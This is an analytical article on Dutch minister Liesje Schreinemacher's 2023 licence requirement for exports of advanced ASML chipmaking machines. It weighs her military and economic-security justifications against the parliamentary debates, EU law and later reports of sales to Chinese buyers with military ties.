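# Liesje Schreinemacher's security case for restricting exports of chipmaking equipment

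## Schreinemacher, ASML and the 2023 export controls

Liesje Schreinemacher, a Dutch lawyer born in 1983 and a member of the liberal-conservative VVD (People's Party for Freedom and Democracy), was minister for foreign trade and development aid in Prime Minister Mark Rutte's fourth government. In June 2023 she signed an order requiring companies to get the minister's permission to export certain advanced chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. These include some made by ASML, the Dutch company that leads the world in machines that print circuits onto chips. She justified the order on grounds of "(inter)national security", the term Dutch official papers use for the security of the Netherlands, its allies and the wider world. The order names no country, but the argument about it in parliament and the press was almost entirely about China and how far the United States had pushed the Dutch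 to act.

### Her office and her time in it

Schreinemacher had sat in the European Parliament since 2019. She joined the Dutch government on 10 January 2022, when the king swore in the new cabinet (Government of the Netherlands, *New Minister of Foreign Affairs and Minister for Foreign Trade*, 2022). As minister for foreign trade, she was responsible for decisions on exports of arms and of dual-use goods, meaning goods, software and technology that can serve both civilian and military purposes. She explained how export control works in a letter of 1 December 2022 to the House of Representatives, the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, 2022). EU law sets the common rules, but each member state decides whether to grant a licence. In the Netherlands, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs carries out the policy with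 Customs. She wrote that the policy aims to keep exports from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, to conventional military use or to human rights violations.

Schreinemacher announced and signed the 2023 order and was in office when it took effect, but other ministers were responsible for some later Dutch decisions on chip machines. *Besluit van 29 november 2023 nr. 2023002831 houdende een tijdelijke voorziening* (2023), a royal decree printed in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, relieved her of her duties for the period of her pregnancy and childbirth and replaced her with Geoffrey van Leeuwen, a diplomat from the same party. Van Leeuwen held the post from 4 December 2023 to 15 April 2024, so a minister's letter from February 2024 is his. Schreinemacher then returned until 2 July 2024. Her successor, Reinette Klever, was in office that September when the Government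 of the Netherlands announced wider controls in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024).

### What ASML makes

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A lithography machine, the kind ASML makes, projects each layer's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch material away or lay down new films. The South China Morning Post's *Dutch minister says can't blindly follow US diktat* listed ASML among a handful of companies that dominate the chipmaking equipment market, along with Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

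How fine a pattern a lithography machine can print depends heavily on the wavelength of its light. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML builds, use 13.5 nanometres. The best DUV machines make up part of the difference through immersion, in which a layer of water between the lens and the wafer allows finer patterns than air does. DUV is the older technology, but it is not harmless, as Schreinemacher told members of parliament on 21 December 2022 in a debate that the Tweede Kamer published as *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023). She said that such machines can make high-grade chips in combination with certain other technologies, though people may once have thought they could make only "mature" chips, the household kind.

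Chips are hard to subject to export controls because they are in everything electronic, from phones and refrigerators to vital infrastructure and military equipment. Schreinemacher called them "inherently dual use" for that reason in her December letter. In the same debate, Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party asked about Dutch chips in Iranian drones that had killed people in Ukraine. Schreinemacher answered that these were very ordinary chips, of the sort found in a microwave oven or a sandwich toaster. No export control list covered chips at the time, and she thought listing the mature ones would bring almost the whole chip trade to a halt. The controls she was preparing started instead with the equipment used to make the most advanced chips. Only a few Dutch companies make that equipment.

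### A licence requirement and a ban

Article 2 of the 2023 order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), forbids the export of listed equipment without a licence from the minister. The exporter applies through Customs and states the destination, the recipient and the end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract and a declaration of how the buyer will use the machine. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and can withdraw it later for reasons of foreign or security policy. Shipments within the EU need no licence under the order. The government expected 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that.

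The order therefore left ministers to decide whether a given machine could go to a given customer, and how much it restricted depended on those decisions. EUV machines show how far that discretion can reach. They were already on the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states, including Russia, that agrees by consensus on which arms and dual-use goods to control. The EU copies what the group adopts into Annex I, the common list attached to its Dual-Use Regulation (Regulation 2021/821). Exporters need a licence for anything on that list, but listing does not itself prohibit a sale. Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* attributes the halt in EUV sales to China to Prime Minister Rutte, who agreed to it after White House officials shared a classified intelligence report in July 2019. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, also attributed the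 restriction to American pressure in an interview reported in Reuters' *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML's CEO questions U.S. export rules on China* (2022). Formally, ASML's licence application was still pending. In a letter of 27 October 2020, Sigrid Kaag, then trade minister, wrote that the cabinet never gives information about pending licence applications, but she made a one-off exception for ASML's in a confidential annex.

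On 22 November 2022, Schreinemacher told the Dutch House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) during its weekly question hour (*Vragenuur*) that the control of EUV came from agreements among a great many countries, not from a bilateral deal with the United States. That is a fair description of the listing, but it does not cover the separate decision to let no EUV machine go to China.

### The three-goal framework

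When Dutch officials assess an ordinary dual-use export, they look at the product and what someone could do with it, at the end user and at the country of destination. Schreinemacher wrote in the December letter that this did not do justice to the unique nature and importance of chip technology. The cabinet had therefore added a strategic framework for that sector alone. It takes national security as its starting point and sets three goals:

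1. to prevent Dutch goods from contributing to unwanted end use, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction;
2. to prevent unwanted strategic dependencies;
3. to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.

Schreinemacher restated the goals in March 2023 in slightly different words. Officials weigh each case against all three, and she added that how they do this can change over time. Apart from the phrase about national security, the text does not rank the goals, so it is unclear what should happen when a sale would help Dutch technological leadership but also carry a military risk.

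The cabinet adopted this test on 18 December 2020, a little over a year before Schreinemacher took office. Kaag sent it to the House the same day with a one-paragraph letter, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2020), and made the text available for members to read in confidence. The framework describes how to judge individual cases. Schreinemacher put it to a new use, as the basis for a national control list.

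Schreinemacher's national control list seems to have been the first in the Netherlands under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation. It was the second in the EU, about three weeks after Spain's. According to the University of Liège's *First EU autonomous controls on the export of dual-use items*, the European Commission published its first compilation of national lists under the regulation on 20 October 2023. It contained her list and the Spanish one, which Spain had adopted on 31 May and which covers quantum computers and some chip technology. The compilation does not rule out older Dutch lists under earlier EU law.

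### From the American rules to the Dutch order

According to press accounts, American officials had raised DUV with the Dutch well before the autumn of 2022. Laurens Dassen, of the pro-European party Volt, asked Schreinemacher whether the US deputy commerce secretary, Don Graves, had asked her on 1 June for an export ban on the older DUV machines. In her reply of 8 November (Dassen and Schreinemacher, 2022, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*), she declined to discuss a confidential conversation, but accepted that the American request might also have economic motives.

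By then the US government had acted alone, adopting rules on 7 October 2022 that restricted exports of chips and chip technology to China. Schreinemacher told the House that American companies could in principle no longer export very advanced chips to China, or American chip technology with applications in areas such as AI. "US persons", which includes American citizens and residents, were to stop working on advanced chip production there. The rules affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff. *Dutch will restrict China chip exports 'on their own terms'* (WorldECR, 2022) quotes the rules' stated aim of limiting China's access to advanced computing chips and its ability to maintain supercomputers and manufacture advanced chips.

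Schreinemacher's first extended public response was an interview with the newspaper NRC on 18 November. She expected the Netherlands to introduce some controls, but on its own terms, and said she could imagine looking at the chip market "with a more critical eye", in the South China Morning Post's translation. Four days later, Marieke Koekkoek of Volt asked her in the House whether a Dutch "first step" would not be a step towards the United States, taken without the rest of Europe. Schreinemacher replied that she saw it as a step in the interest of Dutch national security, and listed the three goals as its basis. Alexander Hammelburg of the liberal party D66 objected to having to learn the minister's thinking from a newspaper. The next morning, his office asked for a letter on the talks with the United States and Japan that would explain both the economic interests and the consequences for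 security (Dubbeldam, 2022, *E-mailprocedure brief VS exportbeleid*).

The letter of 1 December was the result. The committee debate followed on 21 December, after press reports that the cabinet had already agreed to restrict exports to China. Hammelburg, Sjoerdsma and colleagues (2022) had put written questions about those reports in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*. In the debate, members questioned the framework. Hammelburg thought it lacked a fourth criterion, an analysis of future military and economic threats. Schreinemacher thought the existing three covered this but promised to look again with the ministers of foreign affairs and defence. Mustafa Amhaouch of the Christian Democrats objected that companies cannot plan around criteria if the government keeps reassessing what falls under them. Schreinemacher agreed that companies needed as much clarity as possible, though she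 had just told him that the technology and what other countries do with it keep changing.

Schreinemacher announced the decision on 8 March 2023 in a second letter, published by the Tweede Kamer under the same title, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023). The cabinet had concluded from technological developments and the geopolitical context that national and international security required wider controls. She named deposition, which lays thin films on the wafer, and the most advanced DUV immersion lithography. The Netherlands would propose these controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but consensus was unlikely because Russia could block it. The cabinet would therefore set up a national list in parallel, which EU law permits on grounds of public security.

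Schreinemacher signed the order on 23 June 2023. The gazette published it on 30 June, and it came into force on 1 September. It covers lithography machines, several kinds of deposition equipment, some accessories for EUV, and the related software and technology. In the accompanying statement, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023), she said, "We've taken this step on national security grounds". The statement also described the measure as country-neutral.

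Part of her list has since become EU law. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) removed some items from the Dutch list because the Commission had added them to Annex I, effective 15 November 2025. These very probably include the DUV machines of 2023, because the lithography item still on the Dutch list begins just where the 2023 item ended.

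### What she said in public and what she said in confidence

Most of Schreinemacher's argument is set out in Dutch, in her letters, her written answers, the verbatim reports of debates and the explanatory note to the order. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has translated the order and three government letters into English in *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Related Government Documents*.

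Schreinemacher gave part of her reasoning only to members of parliament. The letter of 1 December had a confidential annex, which they could inspect but not publish, and they had confidential briefings on 1 and 8 December. She would not disclose other governments' positions, and proposals to the Wassenaar Arrangement are secret under the group's rules. When Koekkoek asked on 21 December whether DUV had once been on the Wassenaar list and had come off it, Schreinemacher spoke about weighing Dutch interests without answering yes or no. She told the committee that the letter contained what she could share.

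Her public case may therefore be weaker than her confidential one. The annex could contain specific intelligence about military use, whereas the public letters describe risk in general terms. Outsiders cannot check this evidence, so it adds little to a public justification. Koekkoek's response is one small indication of how those who heard the confidential case received it. She had attended the briefings and said she did not feel uninformed, but in the December debate she still wanted the cabinet to ask whether the controls served Dutch security or the economic interests of the United States.

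## Preventing military use: the public security ground

Schreinemacher's fullest public statement of her military argument is a few paragraphs in the explanatory note to the 2023 order, published with the order in the Staatscourant. She writes that the machines are used to develop and produce chips with "an advanced architecture". Such chips can make a crucial contribution to certain advanced military applications, and states can use them to develop high-grade weapon systems and weapons of mass destruction. Uncontrolled export of the machines therefore affects public security, "including international peace and stability". She concludes that the government must be able to check who will use a machine, and for what, before it is exported.

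### From a machine to a weapon

That these machines serve to make advanced chips is easy to check, because the annex to the order defines them largely by what they can do. One entry covers equipment that fills gaps narrower than 25 nanometres with insulating material and leaves no voids. Another covers equipment for depositing the metals that regulate a transistor's threshold voltage, the voltage at which it switches on. For DUV lithography the annex sets two limits, and a machine needs a licence only if it meets both. It must be able to print features of 45 nanometres or less, and to align a new pattern with an earlier one to within 1.5 nanometres. The feature size comes from a standard formula:

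$$\text{smallest feature} = \frac{K \times \text{wavelength}}{\text{numerical aperture}}$$

The annex sets K at 0.25. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and in air it cannot exceed 1. A 193-nanometre machine without water between lens and wafer therefore gets no lower than about 48 nanometres (0.25 × 193), so only immersion machines fall within the limit. The alignment limit then exempts the less precise immersion machines. Alignment matters because factories make finer patterns with DUV by splitting one layer across several exposures, which must line up.

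Schreinemacher gives much less support for the link between advanced chips and weapons. She writes that the chips can contribute to "certain" military applications but names none, and she does not explain how an advanced chip would help a state build weapons of mass destruction. American officials had at least named supercomputers when they explained their own rules in October 2022.

In her last step, she treats another state's weapons as a matter of Dutch public security. In the Werner case of 1995, about a German company that wanted to export an industrial furnace to Libya, the EU's Court of Justice held that public security includes a member state's external security, which a serious disturbance of peaceful relations between nations can affect. The legal term is therefore broad enough for her argument, but whether these particular exports pose such a danger depends on the evidence.

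### Article 9 and the Dutch decree

Article 9 of the European Union's Dual-Use Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), lets a member state ban or license exports of dual-use goods that are not on the common list, for reasons of public security (including the prevention of terrorist acts) or human rights. Article 4 of the Dutch Strategic Goods Decree (*Besluit strategische goederen*) lets the minister for foreign trade do this by ministerial order. The power is much older than the dispute about ASML, since the original decree, published in the Staatsblad (2008), the official bulletin of Dutch laws and decrees, already had the same two grounds, though it referred to an earlier EU regulation. In October 2024 the trade ministry used Articles 9 and 4 to control further goods, in the Staatscourant's *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik*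 (2024).

The note is mostly about weapons, partly because commercial advantage is not among the grounds for restricting exports. Apart from one sentence on other long-term security interests, it makes no economic case. Schreinemacher calls the licence requirement proportionate, given the security implications and the exceptional Dutch position in the chip supply chain. She estimates that it would cost companies at most €334,000 at the start and €54,000 a year after that, which covers paperwork but not lost sales.

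Schreinemacher's letters of December 2022 and March 2023 omit a good reason for a national list. The foreign ministry explained it to the Dutch television news programme Nieuwsuur in November 2025, in replies published online by the public broadcaster NOS (2025). Under the Dual-Use Regulation, exporters who know that unlisted goods have a military end use must report this only if the destination is under an arms embargo. The EU's arms embargo on China is a political declaration from 1989 and does not meet the Regulation's definition of an embargo. A company that sells unlisted goods to China therefore has no duty to report that the buyer is military, unless it has indications of a link to weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems. The ministry added that companies often report military buyers anyway. It can also require a licence for a particular transaction, under strict conditions.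 Without a national list, however, the prior check that Schreinemacher wanted would have depended on the ministry hearing of a sale in time.

The order does not apply to shipments within the EU, so a company could in principle move a machine to another member state and export it from there. To prevent this, other member states can use Article 10 of the Regulation to require licences for the same goods once the European Commission has published a country's national list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains. Schreinemacher promised in March 2023 to seek their support but did not expect all of them to follow. She wrote that few countries had such equipment and that no member state had yet used the provision.

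### Why she did not wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement

In her letter of 8 March 2023 to the Tweede Kamer, Schreinemacher wrote that she preferred a multilateral control because it would be the most effective. The previous December she had said only that updating the Wassenaar list was "difficult" because of some members. In March she named Russia as a member that could block the Dutch proposals, and added that the technology had to be controlled as soon as possible.

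Schreinemacher had a convincing reason to act nationally, because the Wassenaar Arrangement includes Russia and was unlikely to agree in 2023 on a control meant to keep military technology from Western rivals. That reason does not show that the machines are dangerous. The urgency also had limits, since almost six months passed between her announcement and the day the order took effect. Companies could meanwhile ship the new items without a Dutch licence, unless the ministry intervened in a specific case. Schreinemacher had written that companies needed time to adapt.

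### What a licence can check

Officials judge each application by the same criteria as an ordinary dual-use export, including the product and the country of destination. In March 2023, Derk Jan Eppink of the right-wing party JA21 asked Schreinemacher why her letter had not mentioned China. She replied on 11 April, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (2023), that Dutch export control policy is country-neutral. Eppink also asked whether a clear dividing line would be better than judging each case. Schreinemacher answered that the risk of unwanted end use differs between transactions, even when the goods go to the same country.

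The policy is neutral in that the same goods need a licence for any destination outside the EU. But officials weigh the destination, among other things, when deciding on an application, so the minister may grant a licence for a machine going to Taiwan and refuse one for an identical machine going to China.

Eppink also worried that Dutch machines could still reach China through middlemen or friendly countries. Schreinemacher said that officials assess this risk too and can reject an application if they have reasonable doubts. She added that the machines are large and complex and place technical demands on the site, so a buyer cannot simply install one somewhere else. Staff from the Netherlands would always be involved in setting up a machine and getting it to work, which also requires export licences.

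The application form asks for the end user of the machine. This helps when a machine changes hands, but not when the buyer keeps it and makes chips for the armed forces. The military use, if there is one, then begins with the chips, perhaps years later, and following them is hardly possible. When Jasper van Dijk proposed a tracking system for goods that might end up in weapons, in a Tweede Kamer debate on 21 December 2022, Schreinemacher doubted that anyone could follow millions and millions of chips. The order does give the minister some leverage over a buyer after delivery. Maintenance exports for listed equipment have needed a licence since 2023, according to the ministry's replies to Nieuwsuur, and the minister can still withdraw a licence.

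Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the review is in practice. The ministry told Nieuwsuur that it had granted 740 dual-use licences for China between October 2020 and October 2025. That count includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan and covers all kinds of dual-use goods. The ministry does not disclose refusals. It also had 55 "global" licences for China in force, held by 41 companies. A global licence covers a series of exports. Some name no end user, and in those cases the company does part of the checking and the licence excludes military buyers. The 2023 order does not specify the type of licence, and the ministry did not say whether any of the 55 cover chipmaking equipment.

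Diversion came up again in June 2026, after a press report that the United States had accused ASML of selling EUV technology to China. The Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's internal memo *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026) addresses written questions about the report from JA21 member Hoogeveen. The ministry answered that Dutch authorities base enforcement decisions on Dutch law, objective facts and their own assessment of the risk. Schreinemacher's points about size and installation would not help much if the technology were parts or know-how, which are easier to move than a whole machine.

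### Whether weapons need advanced chips

Marieke Koekkoek challenged the military argument in the December debate. She said that most military applications use old technology, which China has mastered itself. Artificial intelligence and cloud computing do need more advanced chips, but in her view those required EUV machines, which were already on the control list. She therefore asked what purpose controlling DUV again would serve. As she understood it, the United States had insisted in 2014 on taking DUV off the Wassenaar list. She suspected that the American motives were partly economic.

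Schreinemacher did not answer this directly. She gave a technical reply a little later, when Mustafa Amhaouch asked whether chip technology was a grey area. She said that DUV machines can make high-grade chips in combination with certain other technologies. In March she made the same point about the most advanced immersion machines and added that other countries make some of those technologies.

If Schreinemacher was right about the machines, Koekkoek was wrong to assume that advanced chips require EUV. Chipmakers can expose a layer several times, which makes her claim technically plausible and fits the alignment limit in the annex. ASML, however, wrote in its replies to Nieuwsuur, which NOS (2025) also published, that the machines it supplies to Chinese chipmakers are old technology and cannot make the most advanced chips. Both statements can be true, because ASML wrote this in November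 2025, when its best DUV machines had needed a licence for two years.

Koekkoek's first point, that most weapons do not need such chips, went unanswered. The cases before parliament at the time support it. The Dutch chips in Iranian drones were ordinary. In September 2022 Schreinemacher's party colleague Klink asked about a report that Dutch chip producers were on a Russian shopping list for replenishing missile stocks. She answered that November in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Klink (VVD) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (2022). Both cases were about buying chips, and a licence requirement for the most advanced chipmaking machines would not have stopped either. After Schreinemacher left office, the government told the Tweede Kamer that Russia's military industry still seemed to depend heavily on imported Western parts. Simple chips can clearly be dangerous, but the order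 was not designed to control them. When Eppink asked about more common technology, Schreinemacher said that the cabinet would consider further measures if such exports turned out to harm security.

Her argument is stronger as a claim about future weapons. An army that fights with old chips today may need advanced ones in ten years, and a chipmaking machine sold now could still be running then. But to make that case, she would have needed to say something about what those future weapons might be.

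### Hammelburg's fourth criterion

In the same debate, Alexander Hammelburg proposed a fourth criterion, calling for a security analysis for the next five, ten or twenty years. He said the framework did not address at all how to keep a country like China from eventually threatening Dutch security.

The second look that Schreinemacher had promised took nine months. On 26 September 2023, when the order had been in force for more than three weeks, she reported that the cabinet had concluded that no fourth criterion was necessary. She wrote in her covering letter to the annual report on export control that an analysis of future security was already an integral part of each assessment (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023).

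Her reply settles how officials are supposed to apply the framework. It does not answer Hammelburg's underlying question, because the letter contains no analysis of future threats and does not name a document that contains one. Parts of such an analysis may well have to stay secret. But the government publishes general assessments of threats from other states, and a few pages on chips and future weapons would have fit there.

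### The evidence she made public

Schreinemacher did refer to such assessments in her letter of 1 December 2022 to the Tweede Kamer, where she wrote that officials use both confidential and public sources to analyse risks. Her sources for judging dual-use exports in general included the second *Dreigingsbeeld Statelijke Actoren*, a threat assessment on state actors from three days earlier, and reports by the civilian and military intelligence services, the AIVD and the MIVD. She quoted no finding from them about chips or chipmaking machines.

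That month, after press reports of an agreement to restrict exports to China, members of the Tweede Kamer asked Schreinemacher in writing which security risks the Netherlands would have run without such an agreement. She referred them to the December letter and the confidential briefing.

In her letters, the explanatory note and the December debate, Schreinemacher never named a weapon, military programme or buyer that would have benefited from the machines. She did not use artificial intelligence as an argument either, though it would have been an obvious example of an advanced use with military value. The December letter mentions AI only as an example of what the American rules cover, and she did not take it up when Koekkoek raised it in the debate.

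### Deliveries to buyers with military ties

A concrete case came three years later, when Nieuwsuur reported on 9 December 2025 that ASML had sold parts to a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned company. Reuters' *Leading Chip Equipment Maker ASML Sales Linked to Chinese Military* (2025) describes CETC as an important supplier to the Chinese army. In 2024 the buyer, CETC's 24th Research Institute in Chongqing, received a part for adjusting a chipmaking machine. The institute's brochures describe it as the home of China's only national laboratory for military computer chips, according to Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China*.

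Nieuwsuur had linked five Chinese customers of ASML to the defence industry and asked the ministry about them. They were the CETC institute, the Shenzhen International Quantum Academy, GTA Semiconductor, Si En (Qingdao) and a subsidiary of the large chipmaker SMIC. ASML would not discuss customers, but said that the list contained older, generic parts and materials that needed no licence, and that national security is for governments to judge.

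The ministry's position narrowed as the questions became more specific. In October it wrote that supplies to the Chinese defence industry were "undesirable" for several reasons, including China's military cooperation with Russia. At the end of November Nieuwsuur asked whether it was desirable for lithography products to reach companies with ties to that industry. The ministry said only that its policy aims to keep goods that require a licence away from unwanted end users. It explained that some parts are outside the controls, even if a machine cannot run without them, because buyers can easily get them elsewhere. It would not comment on individual companies.

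In *ASML deserved better*, Sanne van der Lugt of the Leiden Asia Centre sharply criticised Nieuwsuur's report for not specifying which parts ASML delivered or for which systems, and for relying on four anonymous experts for the claim that the parts were crucial. Without those details nobody can tell whether the parts helped to make advanced chips, so the deliveries do not prove that the 2023 order failed to do what it was written to do. They do show that the order falls far short of preventing military use in general. It selects goods by how advanced they are, so a military laboratory can buy parts for an older machine without the check on end users that Schreinemacher had called necessary.

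The quantum academy case would be more serious if Nieuwsuur's reading is correct. According to Briefly's summary of the Techzine article, ASML delivered a DUV machine to the academy on 5 February 2024, when the order was in force and Geoffrey van Leeuwen was standing in for Schreinemacher. The academy studies quantum sensing, which the MIVD has warned about. Nieuwsuur reasoned that the ministry must have granted a licence because DUV machines are subject to export control. But the order covered only immersion machines that met the alignment limit. An older or less precise DUV machine could have gone to Shenzhen without a Dutch licence, and the ministry has not said which kind ASML delivered.

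## Economic security: dependence and technological leadership

The cabinet's framework for chip technology has three goals: preventing military use, preventing unwanted strategic dependencies, and keeping Dutch technological leadership. The second and third are largely economic, but Schreinemacher treated them as part of security. On 22 November 2022 she told the Tweede Kamer that EU countries widely shared Dutch concerns about China, for both national and economic security. She did not define economic security or use the term in either of her two letters on chip exports. The term usually means protecting a country against harmful dependence on others and the loss of key technology, which is close to the second and third goals.

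### Dependence on one country

Schreinemacher explained dependence most clearly at the end of that question hour, after Hammelburg said that the American request was also about independence from China. She agreed, and asked how far the Netherlands wanted to depend on one country for its chips, face masks or raw materials. She said that 90% of "our raw materials" came from China or through it, and that this was simply too much.

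The figure cannot be right for raw materials as a whole, because the Netherlands gets most of its oil, gas and iron ore elsewhere. She probably meant critical raw materials, such as the rare earths used in magnets. She used that narrower term in a committee debate on 6 July 2023, transcribed in the Tweede Kamer's *China* (2023). She said that companies mine some of these materials in Africa, but the ore goes to China for refining before it reaches Europe.

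The Netherlands imports chips, masks and raw materials, and requiring a licence to export machines does not directly secure those supplies. Export controls can affect dependence only through what buyers do with the machines. For example, Chinese factories with Dutch equipment might win so much of the chip market that Europe would depend on them. Schreinemacher came closest to this argument on 21 December 2022, when she told a committee of the Tweede Kamer that the government must watch how other countries use the technology and whether they are trying to gain a monopoly. She did not say which country or which chips she meant.

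If the danger was dependence on Chinese chips, the 2023 order restricted the wrong machines. It covers equipment for the most advanced chips, for which Europe depends mainly on Taiwan. In July 2023 Schreinemacher called a military conflict there potentially disastrous for the world's chip supply. China was expanding fastest in mature chips, and the order left most of the equipment for making them uncontrolled. In October 2025, after the Dutch government had intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, China blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in its Chinese factory. European carmakers soon warned that production might stop. These were simple, cheap chips, and tighter control of advanced lithography would not have made Europe less dependent on them.

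Koekkoek raised a more general objection in the December debate. She described a mutual dependence in which the United States leads in chip design, Asia in production and Europe in the most advanced production methods, and each supplies the others because it needs them. If the Americans shut China out, she argued, much of the production would move to the United States and European companies would have a smaller market, which would seriously limit Europe's strategic autonomy. Schreinemacher replied that Europe should decide which production facilities it wanted and whether they should make mature or advanced chips. She did not discuss whether mutual dependence itself gives protection.

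Mutual dependence may provide less security than Koekkoek hoped. Europe also relied on Russia for gas, and Russia relied on Europe for the income from it, but this did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine or the energy crisis. Derk Boswijk of the Christian Democrats and Sjoerd Sjoerdsma of D66 drew this comparison in the China debate.

### Which dependencies count

Schreinemacher was willing to keep some dependencies on China. In July 2023 she said that some dependencies do no harm, and that getting half of a product from one country is not in itself a reason to phase out the trade. But she said the Netherlands had to reduce its dependence for critical raw materials as fast as possible, through trade policy and partnerships with other suppliers. The government meanwhile continued to insure exports to China against non-payment, with €154 million in policies outstanding.

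This distinction is sensible but needs a criterion, and members of parliament could not get one. In May 2023 Romke de Jong of D66 complained to Schreinemacher that the policy was fragmented and the cabinet kept doing more research, according to the uncorrected transcript in the Tweede Kamer's *Formele Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel* (2023). In July Sjoerdsma asked by what percentage, and by when, the cabinet wanted to reduce the dependencies it had identified. Micky Adriaansens, the minister of economic affairs, answered that the data were too poor to set such targets. She had picked out seven sectors to start with, including chips. Officials judging licence applications at that time therefore had no public standard for when a sale would create an "unwanted" dependency.

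Dependence can also make export controls more harmful to the country that imposes them. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch order appeared in the gazette, China announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Schreinemacher told the committee that the Chinese measures looked generic and did not seem to target any particular country, much as the Dutch government described its own order.

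### Technological leadership as a security interest

In the July debate, Adriaansens gave one reason to treat a commercial lead as a matter of security. Companies such as ASML hold a crucial place in the supply chain, she said, so the Netherlands matters on the world stage and can exert influence. Several members asked how the Netherlands could use that influence against China. Schreinemacher said the country wanted to keep to the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and could not simply stop exporting a product to put pressure on another country. Adriaansens added that, according to an analysis of trade data with significant limitations, other countries hardly depended strategically on Dutch goods.

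A better reason, which Schreinemacher did not spell out, is that a Dutch licence requirement only works while buyers cannot get a comparable machine elsewhere. She came close to saying this in December 2022, when she said that only the Netherlands could supply EUV or DUV machines. That was too strong, since Nikon of Japan also makes DUV machines, including immersion models, but ASML does dominate the market. If ASML lost that position, the Dutch government would lose much of its power to prevent military use.

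Schreinemacher also wanted to protect the Dutch lead from allies. On 22 November Koekkoek urged her to negotiate with the Americans as part of a European front. She answered that the Netherlands would be even worse off if EU countries pooled their interests and then gave DUV technology away to the United States. She wanted to protect Dutch economic interests as well as national security. Her answer shows that the third goal was at least partly about keeping a valuable industry, since it is hard to read as a worry about weapons.

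### The wording in December and in March

Schreinemacher set out the framework in two letters to the Tweede Kamer, and the wording differs in three places. In her letter of 1 December 2022, the third goal was to preserve "Dutch technological leadership and Western standards". Her letter of 8 March 2023 omits Western standards from that goal. It also adds "in the long term" to the second goal, which is to prevent unwanted strategic dependencies, and changes the starting point from national security to "(inter)national security".

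She did not explain any of this. In March she referred to the December letter and presented the goals as the same framework.

The omission of Western standards may mean little. Schreinemacher had already left them out when she listed the goals in November, before the first letter, and she did so again in the December debate. She also never explained whether she meant technical standards, which determine whose equipment works together, or Western values. Still, without the standards, which the Netherlands shares with its allies, the goal narrows to Dutch technological leadership, a national interest that looks more like industrial policy.

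The words "in the long term" may come from Hammelburg's request for a fourth criterion on future threats. Schreinemacher had told him in December that the government also looked at future dependencies and tested for them over a longer period. She did not present the March wording to the House as a response to his request. The addition makes the second goal harder to test, but also a better fit for the order, because a country that masters advanced chips might come to dominate that market many years from now.

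### Investment screening, knowledge security and the Chips Act

In both letters, Schreinemacher wrote that the cabinet did not see export control "in a vacuum", and she named the same three measures alongside it. Investment screening, under a law that took effect in June 2023, lets the government examine and block takeovers of companies with sensitive technology. Knowledge security policy aims to keep sensitive knowledge from leaking abroad, especially from universities and research institutes. The European Chips Act, which was still under negotiation when she wrote, supports chip research and production in the EU.

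She meant the first two measures to protect technology, and she mentioned the Chips Act as an example of what was needed to keep technological leadership. By her own account, the Netherlands therefore also had to invest. The government took the same position while Geoffrey van Leeuwen was standing in for her. In a letter of 21 December 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Innovatiebeleid*, 2023), the ministers for economic affairs and for foreign trade wrote that the Netherlands wanted to prevent chip shortages like the one during the pandemic by developing and producing more at home and in the EU.

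Dutch companies could still take technology out of the country largely unchecked by building factories abroad, since investment screening covers foreign money coming in. In 2023 members of parliament asked about an investment in China by KMWE, a Dutch maker of precision parts. The government replied that the company's production fell outside the new export controls (Tweede Kamer, 2023). When Ruben Brekelmans of the VVD pressed for screening of outgoing investment in the July debate, Schreinemacher supported a European study of the risks first. She wanted to know whether such screening was necessary, proportionate and workable, and said it would be difficult to trace money from one fund into another.

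### Economic aims and public security

The order's legal basis is public security. In Werner, the furnace case of 1995, the EU's Court of Justice also held that this term cannot be narrower for exports to the rest of the world than for trade inside the EU. Otherwise member states would have more freedom to restrict trade with each other than with outsiders. In Leifer, decided the same day, Germany had prosecuted people for delivering industrial plant, parts for it and chemical products to Iraq in the 1980s without a licence. The Court held that where there is a threat to public security, a state may require the exporter to show that dual-use goods are for civil use. The state may also refuse a licence if the goods are objectively suitable for military use, considering, for instance, the political situation in the country of destination. National courts must check that the measure is proportionate.

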